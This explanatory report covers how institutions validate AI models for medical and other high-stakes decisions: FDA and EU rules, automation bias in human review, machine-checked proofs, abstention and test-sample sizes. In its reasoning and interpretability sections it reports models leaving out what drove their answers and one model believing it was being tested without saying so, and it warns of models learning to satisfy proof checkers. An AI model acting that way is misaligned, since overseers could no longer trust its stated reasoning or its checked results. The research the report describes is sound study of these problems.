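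| Device-like answers | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, instructions only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, with 48 FDA examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, instructions only | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with 48 FDA examples | 68% | 76% |

Each figure comes from only 25 answers, so small differences mean little, but the examples clearly did not solve the problem. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may follow instructions better. The FDA's later policy change would have made little difference, because urgent advice still fails the fourth criterion.

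A device-like answer can still be good advice. GPT-4 advised giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, which is standard first aid, and a model that followed the instructions perfectly might have withheld that advice from someone who needed it. The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems generous, because their table of selected answers shows Llama-3 recommending aspirin for stroke, anaphylaxis and opioid overdose. Aspirin is not the standard first response to any of these, and it can be dangerous if bleeding caused the stroke.

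Weissman and colleagues discuss some ways to regulate these models. Developers could find a better way to confine a model to its FDA-authorised uses. The FDA could instead authorise a model for decision support in general, though nobody knows how best to test something so broad. It could also assess the company instead of each product, but a well-run company can still make a model that is poor at recognising sepsis.

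### How intended use misses a model that everyone uses

Two companies could build products on the same language model. One might advertise an adviser for patients with chest pain, so it would need the FDA's permission. The other might sell an office assistant and warn customers not to use it for medical decisions. A doctor could ask both products the same question about the same patient and get identical answers, but only the first company would have to produce any evidence. The rule therefore rewards companies for making no medical claims and places the greater burden on a company that wants to test its product for medical use.

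Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted in the trade publication MedTech Dive, described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", and many companies are sticking to administrative work or to following up on established guidelines until the FDA clarifies what evidence it wants.

Clinicians use general models for medical work anyway. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), an interview study of trainee family doctors in Germany, found that they often used language models to suggest diagnoses they had not considered. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one of them said. That is close to the attitude the fourth criterion assumes, though interviews can't show how often doctors act on it.

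Medical disclaimers have nearly vanished from the models' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) screened answers to 500 medical questions and found that the share with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to 0.97 per cent in 2025. For models that interpreted medical images, the share fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent. A company can still keep a disclaimer in its terms of use, which may help its legal position even if few users see it.

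Some lawyers and researchers think regulators should look beyond the disclaimers. The law allows the FDA to infer a product's intended use from its design and marketing as well as from the maker's statements. *AI in Medicine* (Martin and Peile, 2026) argues that the intended uses of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, include diagnosing symptoms and referring people for care, which would make it a device. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for regulating chatbots that behave like therapists, citing documented harms, including suicides.

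Their approach works best for a product with a recognisable medical role. It is harder to apply to a general model that answers medical questions among many others. If answering those questions were enough to make a model a device, nearly every chatbot would be one. The FDA would then have to clear each chatbot for a wide range of uses or order it off the market, even for people who use it only to write emails. A hospital has an easier option because it can make a rule about a decision instead of a product. It could forbid its doctors to rely on any model when they discharge patients until someone has validated that model for the purpose, whatever its maker says about its medical use.

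### The same software in Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, and moves into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body has to assess the maker's evidence or procedures before software in any of these classes goes on sale. The kidney software that could avoid FDA regulation would therefore need outside assessment in the EU.

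Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, is closer to the American position. It generally treats decision support as a device if the software applies automated reasoning to a patient's details, but not if it only supplies reference information to a professional who relies on her own knowledge. Under regulations from 2002, based on older EU law, much of this software has fallen into the lowest class, where makers declare for themselves that they comply. (NHS bodies also have to produce a clinical safety case for the health software they use.)

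Both systems leave a gap for general-purpose models. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that language models come under device rules when they are intended to influence clinical decisions. General-purpose models carry disclaimers against this use, but the public increasingly uses them this way.

A professional body can be stricter than the regulator. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (2025), written for colorectal surgeons in Britain and Ireland, describes publicly available generative AI as "currently unsafe for use in direct clinical care" and calls for robust validation and regulatory approval first. This amounts to a default-exclusion rule, and it applies to how surgeons use a model, so a developer's disclaimer makes no difference. But the report only makes recommendations, and a surgeon who ignores them may face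 no penalty.

### Generative devices by late 2026

A developer that accepts regulation has almost no precedent to follow. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

The nearest product is probably DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which the FDA cleared that month, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). DeepHealth built it on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. But the software only marks suspected abnormalities, so a tester can compare its marks with radiologists' findings, which is much simpler than scoring free text.

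Software that drafts X-ray reports has not got as far. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), published in late November, announced that the company behind one such product had joined several others that hold the designation. The designation gives a developer more contact with the FDA and a faster review, but it does not permit the company to sell the product.

The FDA is also testing the opposite default. MedTech Dive describes a pilot called TEMPO that exempts companies from needing authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

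Even authorisation can rest on limited evidence. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* describes an analysis of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Researchers had tested only three for whether they improved patients' health. The others may well have had accuracy studies, like the one behind the Alzheimer's blood test, but an accurate device doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it or have no useful treatment to offer. The analysis also found that gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next, because each maker compares its product with an earlier one. Courts created a similar chain when they admitted bite-mark evidence by citing earlier rulings.

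In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate generative devices. According to Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the agency acknowledges in its discussion paper that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is therefore considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. As in the hospital example, whether this works depends on how soon someone recognises a poor model and switches it off, which could take a long time if the company monitored only doctors' complaints.

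## Checking each output when the system is not validated

An institution that checks every output before relying on it doesn't need to know how often the system is wrong, if the check catches every mistake. The exemption for advice that a clinician can review rests on this idea, and a default-exclusion rule could extend that exemption to any model and any task. But the most reliable checks work for few decisions. Proof-checking software misses almost nothing but works mainly in mathematics. Human reviewers can look at any output, but they miss many mistakes.

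### Proof by machine

A formal proof spells out every step in enough detail for software to check it against the basic rules of logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that it took about 20 work-years to write one for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026 AI wrote one for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It is now practical to check many new results this way, which used to be done for only a few famous theorems.

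OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers shows how a gatekeeper could admit the outputs of an untested model one at a time. About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code. A mathematician can run a paper's code and accept the theorem it proves, whatever mistakes the model made elsewhere. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. But a rule that admitted only machine-checked papers would also have excluded more than half of the release, including many papers in which nobody has found an error.

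The theorem in the code may still differ from the one in the paper. Xena gives the example of a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper's main theorem settles the conjecture in full, while the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

Even a statement that looks right can be wrong if its definitions are wrong. The company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogues the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the theorem's terms, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the catalogue's 26 exceptional groups. The same problem can arise outside mathematics. Software could prove that an infusion pump never exceeds the maximum dose in its specification, but if someone had typed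 milligrams instead of micrograms in that specification, the proof would still be valid and the pump could kill a patient.

The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks each step. The developers say they fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report of it, in an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to prove anything. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had another, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Running two checkers makes it much less likely that a false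 proof will pass by accident. It gives less protection against a model that has learned to produce whatever the checkers accept, so even the strongest kind of checker needs continued testing.

Few high-stakes decisions can be stated as theorems, though software can check parts of some. For example, it can recalculate a benefit payment from a claimant's income and the published rates, but it can't determine whether the claimant lives alone.

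### Sources and records

Software can look up every reference in an answer to see whether it exists. R&D World describes an analysis that found 2,564 papers with one or two invented references and 246 with three or more. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6 per cent of these papers, and none of the retractions were for the invented references. The check takes little effort, but it is most useful before anyone relies on the paper.

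Checking only that a cited paper exists will not catch a retraction. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

Asking whether the source supports the answer is more useful. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology doctors and CORA, an AI system that finds and cites medical literature. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions for which most raters thought at least one source supported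 its answer, and on 65.8 per cent of the others.

The same check made CORA's remaining errors more persuasive. In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. The difference is large, though the numbers are small and the second group may have contained harder questions.

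Checks against records also miss bad judgement. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics where staff had used an assistant based on GPT-4o. They found invented or inaccurate facts in 50 of the assistant's responses, including one that expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses. Even if a check against records had removed every false fact, at least 65 potentially harmful responses would have remained. The most common problems were unsuitable medicines and the omission of an important possible diagnosis. When a response omits a diagnosis, a person checking it against records has no statement about that diagnosis to look up.

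### Human review

A human reviewer can notice what the model left out, but may also show automation bias and accept what it got wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The recommendations were error-free for half the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

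That gap is an average over all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the bad advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. But no group worked without AI, so we can't tell from the trial whether doctors do worse with partly wrong advice than with no advice.

Other studies measured how often clinicians follow wrong advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) showed 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 fictional cases each, 11 of which came with deliberately wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors talk to simulated patients, sometimes with a live AI assistant that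 made its own mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 real cases to 101 US radiologists. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats.

| Study | Source of the wrong advice | How often clinicians followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | Planted by the researchers | 50% |
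| Cusacovich and colleagues | The assistant's own errors | 57% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4's own errors | 25% to 80%, depending on the format |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Harmful recommendations in real consultations | 58%, in full or in part |

Automation bias does not explain all of this, because doctors and models sometimes make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich and colleagues also ran their assistant without showing its output to the doctors, who still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 40 per cent of the cases where it erred. Seeing the suggestion might therefore account for about 17 of the 57 points, and the study was too small to rule out chance.

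Experience helps people catch wrong outputs, but not enough to make their checks reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Among inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, much as a mostly accurate model would in daily use.

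The format of the advice may matter too. Radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice most often when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their answer 63 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent when GPT-4 offered a single wrong diagnosis. This casts some doubt on the FDA's former preference for lists of options. However, GPT-4 did not get the same cases wrong in each format, which may explain some of the difference.

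### How much error remains after review

Suppose that a model is wrong in a share e of cases. Reviewers correct a share c of its errors, but they also overturn a share f of its right answers. Then

remaining error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

At the invented hospital, suppose that the doctors now review the model's advice instead of always following it. They correct 40 per cent of its errors, which is close to the 42 per cent of harmful recommendations that the Kenyan clinicians did not act on, and they overturn 3 per cent of its right answers. If the model is accurate and errs in 5 per cent of cases, the remaining error is

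0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 3% + 2.85% = about 5.9%

If the model is poor and errs in 25 per cent of cases, it is

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.03 = 15% + 2.25% = about 17%

The doctors err in only 10 per cent of cases when they work alone, so a poor model increases errors even when they review all its advice. Review also makes the accurate model's results slightly worse, because the doctors wrongly change more of its right answers than they correct of its few errors. At these values of c and f, review reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time.

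With a 70 per cent chance that the model is accurate, the expected error rate is 9.3 per cent after review, compared with 11 per cent without it. Review is therefore just enough to make the untested model better than the doctors on average. But if the doctors overturned 4 per cent of right answers instead of 3, the rate would be 10.2 per cent and the hospital should keep the model out. Few hospitals could know f that precisely without measuring it.

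The evidence suggests that f can be much higher than 3 per cent. Clinicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues rejected 16.5 per cent of the correct advice. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers, across right and wrong advice, as rejections, and because participants who repeatedly learned that the advice was wrong had reason to be suspicious. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in which experts reviewed 1,000 alerts from a model warning clinicians of possible problems. The experts judged about 92 per cent of the model's outputs to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases and partly in another 57.3 per cent.

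Clinicians who overrule a good system are often wrong. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 499 assessments in which the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times, and their final answer was right in only 33 of those cases. When several diagnoses are possible, a doctor can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another, so c should count only the errors that reviewers correct. The hospital has only two options, so its calculation is simpler.

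This may be why adding a human to a good model often improves results so little. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium (2026)* describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Under both procedures, doctors did better than with their usual resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. For a hospital whose alternative is doctors working without AI, the comparison with usual resources matters more. But an institution that relies on review to make a poor model safe needs evidence of which errors the reviewers catch, which an improvement in average accuracy does not provide.

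### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed tool because a human has the final say, then blame that human when the tool goes wrong, while the people who chose or built the tool escape responsibility.

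Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, rather than simply remove the reviewer. The public would review the agency's justification and evidence before adoption.

The medical trials only partly support Green's argument. In several of them, doctors improved with AI help even though they also accepted some of its errors. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, for instance, doctors who saw CORA's advice corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Green's demand for evidence still holds, because nobody could have predicted those two numbers from a policy that merely told doctors to use their judgement. His argument is also stronger in a benefits office, where a caseworker may have a few minutes per file and a manager who expects her to agree with the software.

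An institution can measure c and f fairly easily. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital could do this with old cases whose outcomes it knows, so that no patient is at risk. If it included 200 pieces of wrong advice and the doctors corrected 80, it would estimate c at 40 per cent, give or take about 7 points.

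Warning reviewers about an AI's error rate may help them catch its mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of cells with help from an AI. On ambiguous images where the AI's advice was wrong, participants initially made errors 29 per cent of the time if they had been told nothing, 20 per cent if they had been told the AI was "80% correct", and 13 per cent if they had been told it was "20% wrong". The warning did not appear to hurt their performance when the AI was right. The finding may not carry over to doctors, and giving such a warning honestly requires measuring the model's error rate first.

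### The model's stated reasoning

A model can usually explain its answer, but the explanation may leave out what determined the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by biasing models towards particular answers, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct option was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models gave plausible reasons for their wrong answers and almost never mentioned the bias.

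Later models that write out long reasoning before they answer have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When models switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are old, and the rates for current models may differ.

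The parole board's chatbot might therefore list a prisoner's good behaviour and steady job prospects when his postcode had moved the score. The board could not detect this by reading the reasons, but it could change only the postcode in the file and see whether the score moved. That would test one suspected influence at a time, and would not show whether the forecast was accurate.

An explanation can still be useful as an argument, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its advice. If a model advises keeping a patient in hospital because a blood test shows heart damage, a doctor can check the test, and heart damage is a good reason to keep the patient in. Readers do not always use explanations this way. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, the correctness of GPT-4's explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed its diagnosis. Radiologists given step-by-step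 explanations had the largest gain in accuracy, 12.2 points over working alone, but GPT-4's diagnoses were also slightly more accurate in that format.

### Letting the model abstain

A model can also leave some cases to people, which is called abstention. This works if the model's errors are concentrated in cases where some signal is low. The signal could be the model's stated confidence, or how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question 20 times.

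Suppose that the hospital has the poor model, which is wrong on 25 per cent of its 10,000 patients. It lets the model decide only the 6,000 cases in which it is most confident, and there it errs 8 per cent of the time. The doctors take the other 4,000 and err in 10 per cent of them. The total is

6,000 × 8% + 4,000 × 10% = 480 + 400 = 880 errors

The doctors alone would make 1,000 errors a year. A model that the hospital should refuse to use on everyone could prevent 120 errors a year if it handled only the right cases. On the 4,000 cases it leaves to the doctors, it would have been wrong about half the time.

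The calculation assumes that the doctors' error rate is the same on both groups of patients. If the model's easy cases are also easy for doctors, the doctors might err in only 6 per cent of the 6,000 patients the model takes, making 360 errors where the model makes 480. Using the model therefore reduces errors only if the doctors would be wrong more than 8 per cent of the time on those patients. The hospital also needs to know that the 8 per cent figure holds for its own patients, and that the model's errors are no more harmful than the doctors'.

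**Conformal prediction** is a way of choosing when a model should abstain. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). The model returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and the method guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. The hospital could use it as follows:

1. Take 999 past patients for whom it knows the right decision, and whom nobody used to build the model.
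2. Have the model give a probability to each option, "keep in" and "send home".
3. Score each patient as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so that bad mistakes get high scores.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 950th as a threshold.
5. For a new patient, calculate a score for each option in the same way and keep every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

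If one option remains, the hospital follows it. If both or neither remain, a doctor decides. On average, the remaining options will include the right one for at least 95 per cent of new patients. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but if they are poor, both options will often remain and doctors will have to decide more cases.

The 95 per cent applies to all patients, including those whose set contains both options. Such a set always contains the right one, so all the failures fall on the remaining patients. If 4,000 of the 10,000 patients get both options, the expected 500 failures fall among the 6,000 whose cases the model decides, and its error rate there is about 8 per cent instead of 5.

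The guarantee is also an average over patients. Coverage could average 95 per cent but be 97 per cent for nine-tenths of patients and 77 per cent for the rest, whose notes use unusual shorthand. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that new patients resemble past ones as if the hospital had drawn both at random from the same pool. A flu epidemic or a new version of the model could break this assumption without any visible sign.

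The hospital therefore needs recent local cases with known answers to set the threshold, and it has to repeat the work when conditions change. The same cases would show how often the model is wrong, so a hospital that can set up abstention properly has already begun to validate the model.

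## Working out how much testing is enough

A hospital that wants to validate its model on recent local cases has to decide how many are enough. Some researchers think no number would be enough, because in their view nobody should base a high-stakes decision on a system whose workings people can't follow.

### Test results and explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to "black box" models, which are either too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by a company. The usual remedy is a second, simpler model that imitates the first to explain it. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise people could use it in place of the black box. Even a close imitation can rely on different facts. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Because both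 are correlated with race, an imitation could get similar predictions from race, and a defendant who read that explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model had used his race.

Rudin prefers models that people can read in full. One of her examples has three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs that many US courts use. Rudin suggests barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require the seller to report how well readable models do at the same task.

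Rudin's proposal would be hard for the parole board's chatbot to meet, because the chatbot would have to outperform those three rules. It would affect the hospital less, because her evidence is strongest for data that fits in columns, such as ages and convictions, where simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. The hospital's model reads free-text notes, which no short list of rules can do. But somebody could build a readable score from the patient's age, pulse and blood tests, and even the weaker version of her proposal would require the vendor to show that its model did better than that score.

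Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque systems using the example of hypothetical software that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that a doctor is justified in trusting a dose if the software is reliable, meaning that it gets most doses right, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known results, checks that the results don't depend on a quirk of the model, the record of earlier uses, and expert judgement. They add that a program which explains a black box is usually opaque too, so it would also need explaining. This is a good objection to explanation software, which Rudin also rejects, but it doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly.

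Doctors have long relied on treatments nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well.

A reliable result still doesn't settle what to do. In Durán and Jongsma's example, software predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby, and two doctors who both believe the prediction might disagree about whether to give antibiotics at once or wait for symptoms. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discussed this gap between believing a result and acting on it in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They found some of the case for opaque systems compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

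In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die. But models trained on the same records had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the score to choose whom to send home might have withheld the care that made those patients safe. The researchers noticed the danger because one of the models was readable and contained the asthma rule. Someone who prefers test records can reply that the tests were the wrong ones, since they measured who dies under usual care, and the decision to send people home needs evidence about people who go home. In principle, a test for the intended use would have caught the fault, but somebody had to realise it was needed, and the researchers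 did so by reading the model.

Readability may also help reviewers catch errors. Suppose an opaque model errs in 5 per cent of cases and doctors catch 10 per cent of its mistakes, while a readable one errs in 7 per cent of cases and they catch 40 per cent. If the doctors never overturn a right answer, 4.5 per cent of decisions go wrong with the opaque model and 4.2 per cent with the readable one. A hospital can test whether its doctors catch that many more. So a gatekeeper can reasonably require test results in every case and use explanations, where they exist, to decide what else to test.

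### What anyone can explain about frontier models

No frontier model is readable in Rudin's sense. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, are trying to change that. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that people can't easily decode these numbers, and that the outputs of earlier tools were complex too. It introduces a method for turning activations into sentences, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt numbers closer to the originals.

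The method helped Anthropic's researchers find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. But training does not directly reward a description for being true, so the researchers confirmed such findings in other ways. If the tool produced the words "possible heart attack" for one of the hospital's patients, the doctors could not assume this was why the model advised keeping the patient in.

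In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December 2026 that the team would shift from its main aim, a full account of how models work, towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a poorer guide. Tools that translate activations into text now support Anthropic's monitors, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

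Cammarata is less cautious in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, a famous example being one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary design problems in early networks, and reports that fixing them made at least 99 per cent of the neurons in one network's last layer easy to interpret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but notes that nobody knows whether it applies to the leading companies' unpublished designs. Understanding most neurons individually would also not be enough to explain why a model advised sending a particular patient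 home.

An explanation needs testing as much as a prediction does. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that matched the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without allowing for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods have the same weakness and produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. A gatekeeper could ask a proponent to run its explanation tool on such a network. If the explanations look as good as those for the proponent's own system, the tool's explanations provide no evidence about that system.

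### Counting clean cases

For now, then, the case for a frontier model has to rest mainly on test results. The arithmetic is simplest when a system makes no mistakes in the test. Suppose that it is wrong in a share p of all cases. If the test cases are independent of each other and representative of the cases it will meet in use, the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has just under a 5 per cent chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of getting 299 out of 299 cases right. If a system does get them all right, people say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent, because a worse system would have passed less than one time in twenty. More generally, after n cases with no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

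The number of cases depends on both the error rate claimed and the confidence demanded:

| Claim about the error rate | Clean cases for 50% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Making the target ten times stricter takes about ten times as many cases, while raising confidence from 50 to 95 per cent takes only about four times as many. Of the two hospitals with different rules, the first (below 2 per cent, on the preponderance of the evidence) would need 35 clean cases, and the second (below 10 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence) would need 44. A trial with 40 clean cases would satisfy only the first.

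A judge applying the preponderance standard to a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent could therefore accept 69 clean cases. Strictly, confidence describes how often a bad system would pass the test, while the legal standard concerns how probable the claim is. The two give almost the same result if the judge starts by treating every error rate as equally likely. A judge who already has good reason to doubt the system should ask for more clean cases.

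Many good systems would also fail a test that demands a perfect score. A system that errs in 0.5 per cent of cases meets the 1 per cent target, but has just a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 cases without an error. A fairer rule allows some errors in a longer test. To support the same claim at 95 per cent confidence, a system may make one error in 473 cases or two in 628. The gatekeeper has to set the number of cases beforehand, because a proponent who can keep adding cases until the system passes will eventually succeed by luck.

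### The hospital's 200 patients

Suppose the hospital runs its model on 200 past patients and the model gets 10 wrong. The observed error rate is 5 per cent, and the 95 per cent upper bound is a little over 8 per cent. That is below the doctors' 10 per cent, so the hospital has good evidence that the model would make fewer mistakes on average.

The comparison is less certain if the doctors' error rate also comes from a sample. If they had made 20 errors on another 200 patients, the model's advantage could plausibly be less than one percentage point. Testing the doctors and the model on the same patients would make the comparison fairer and usually more precise.

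Two hundred cases are too few to learn much about rare disasters. If the model made a fatal mistake with one patient in 1,000, about ten people a year would die at this hospital, yet a sample of 200 would have an 82 per cent chance of containing no such mistake. If the sample contained none, the upper bound on the rate of fatal mistakes would be 1.5 per cent, or 150 patients a year. The test would support using the model for its average performance, but it wouldn't prove that the model won't kill anyone.

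The same problem arises with small groups of patients. Suppose that five of the 200 speak little English, so their notes are short and second-hand. If the model gets all five right, its error rate for such patients could still be as high as 45 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent, the hospital would need to test the model on 299 of these patients and find no errors. A random sample would have to include about 12,000 patients to yield that many, more than the hospital sees in a year. It would do better to search its records for these patients and test the model on them separately.

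If the hospital wanted that assurance for each of ten groups, it would need 2,990 clean cases instead of 299. Even then, if every group's true error rate were exactly 1 per cent, so that none met the target, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one group passed, because each group would have its own chance of passing wrongly. To reduce that overall chance to 5 per cent, the hospital would need 528 clean cases per group, or 5,280 in total. Few hospitals could do this alone, which is another reason to share tests.

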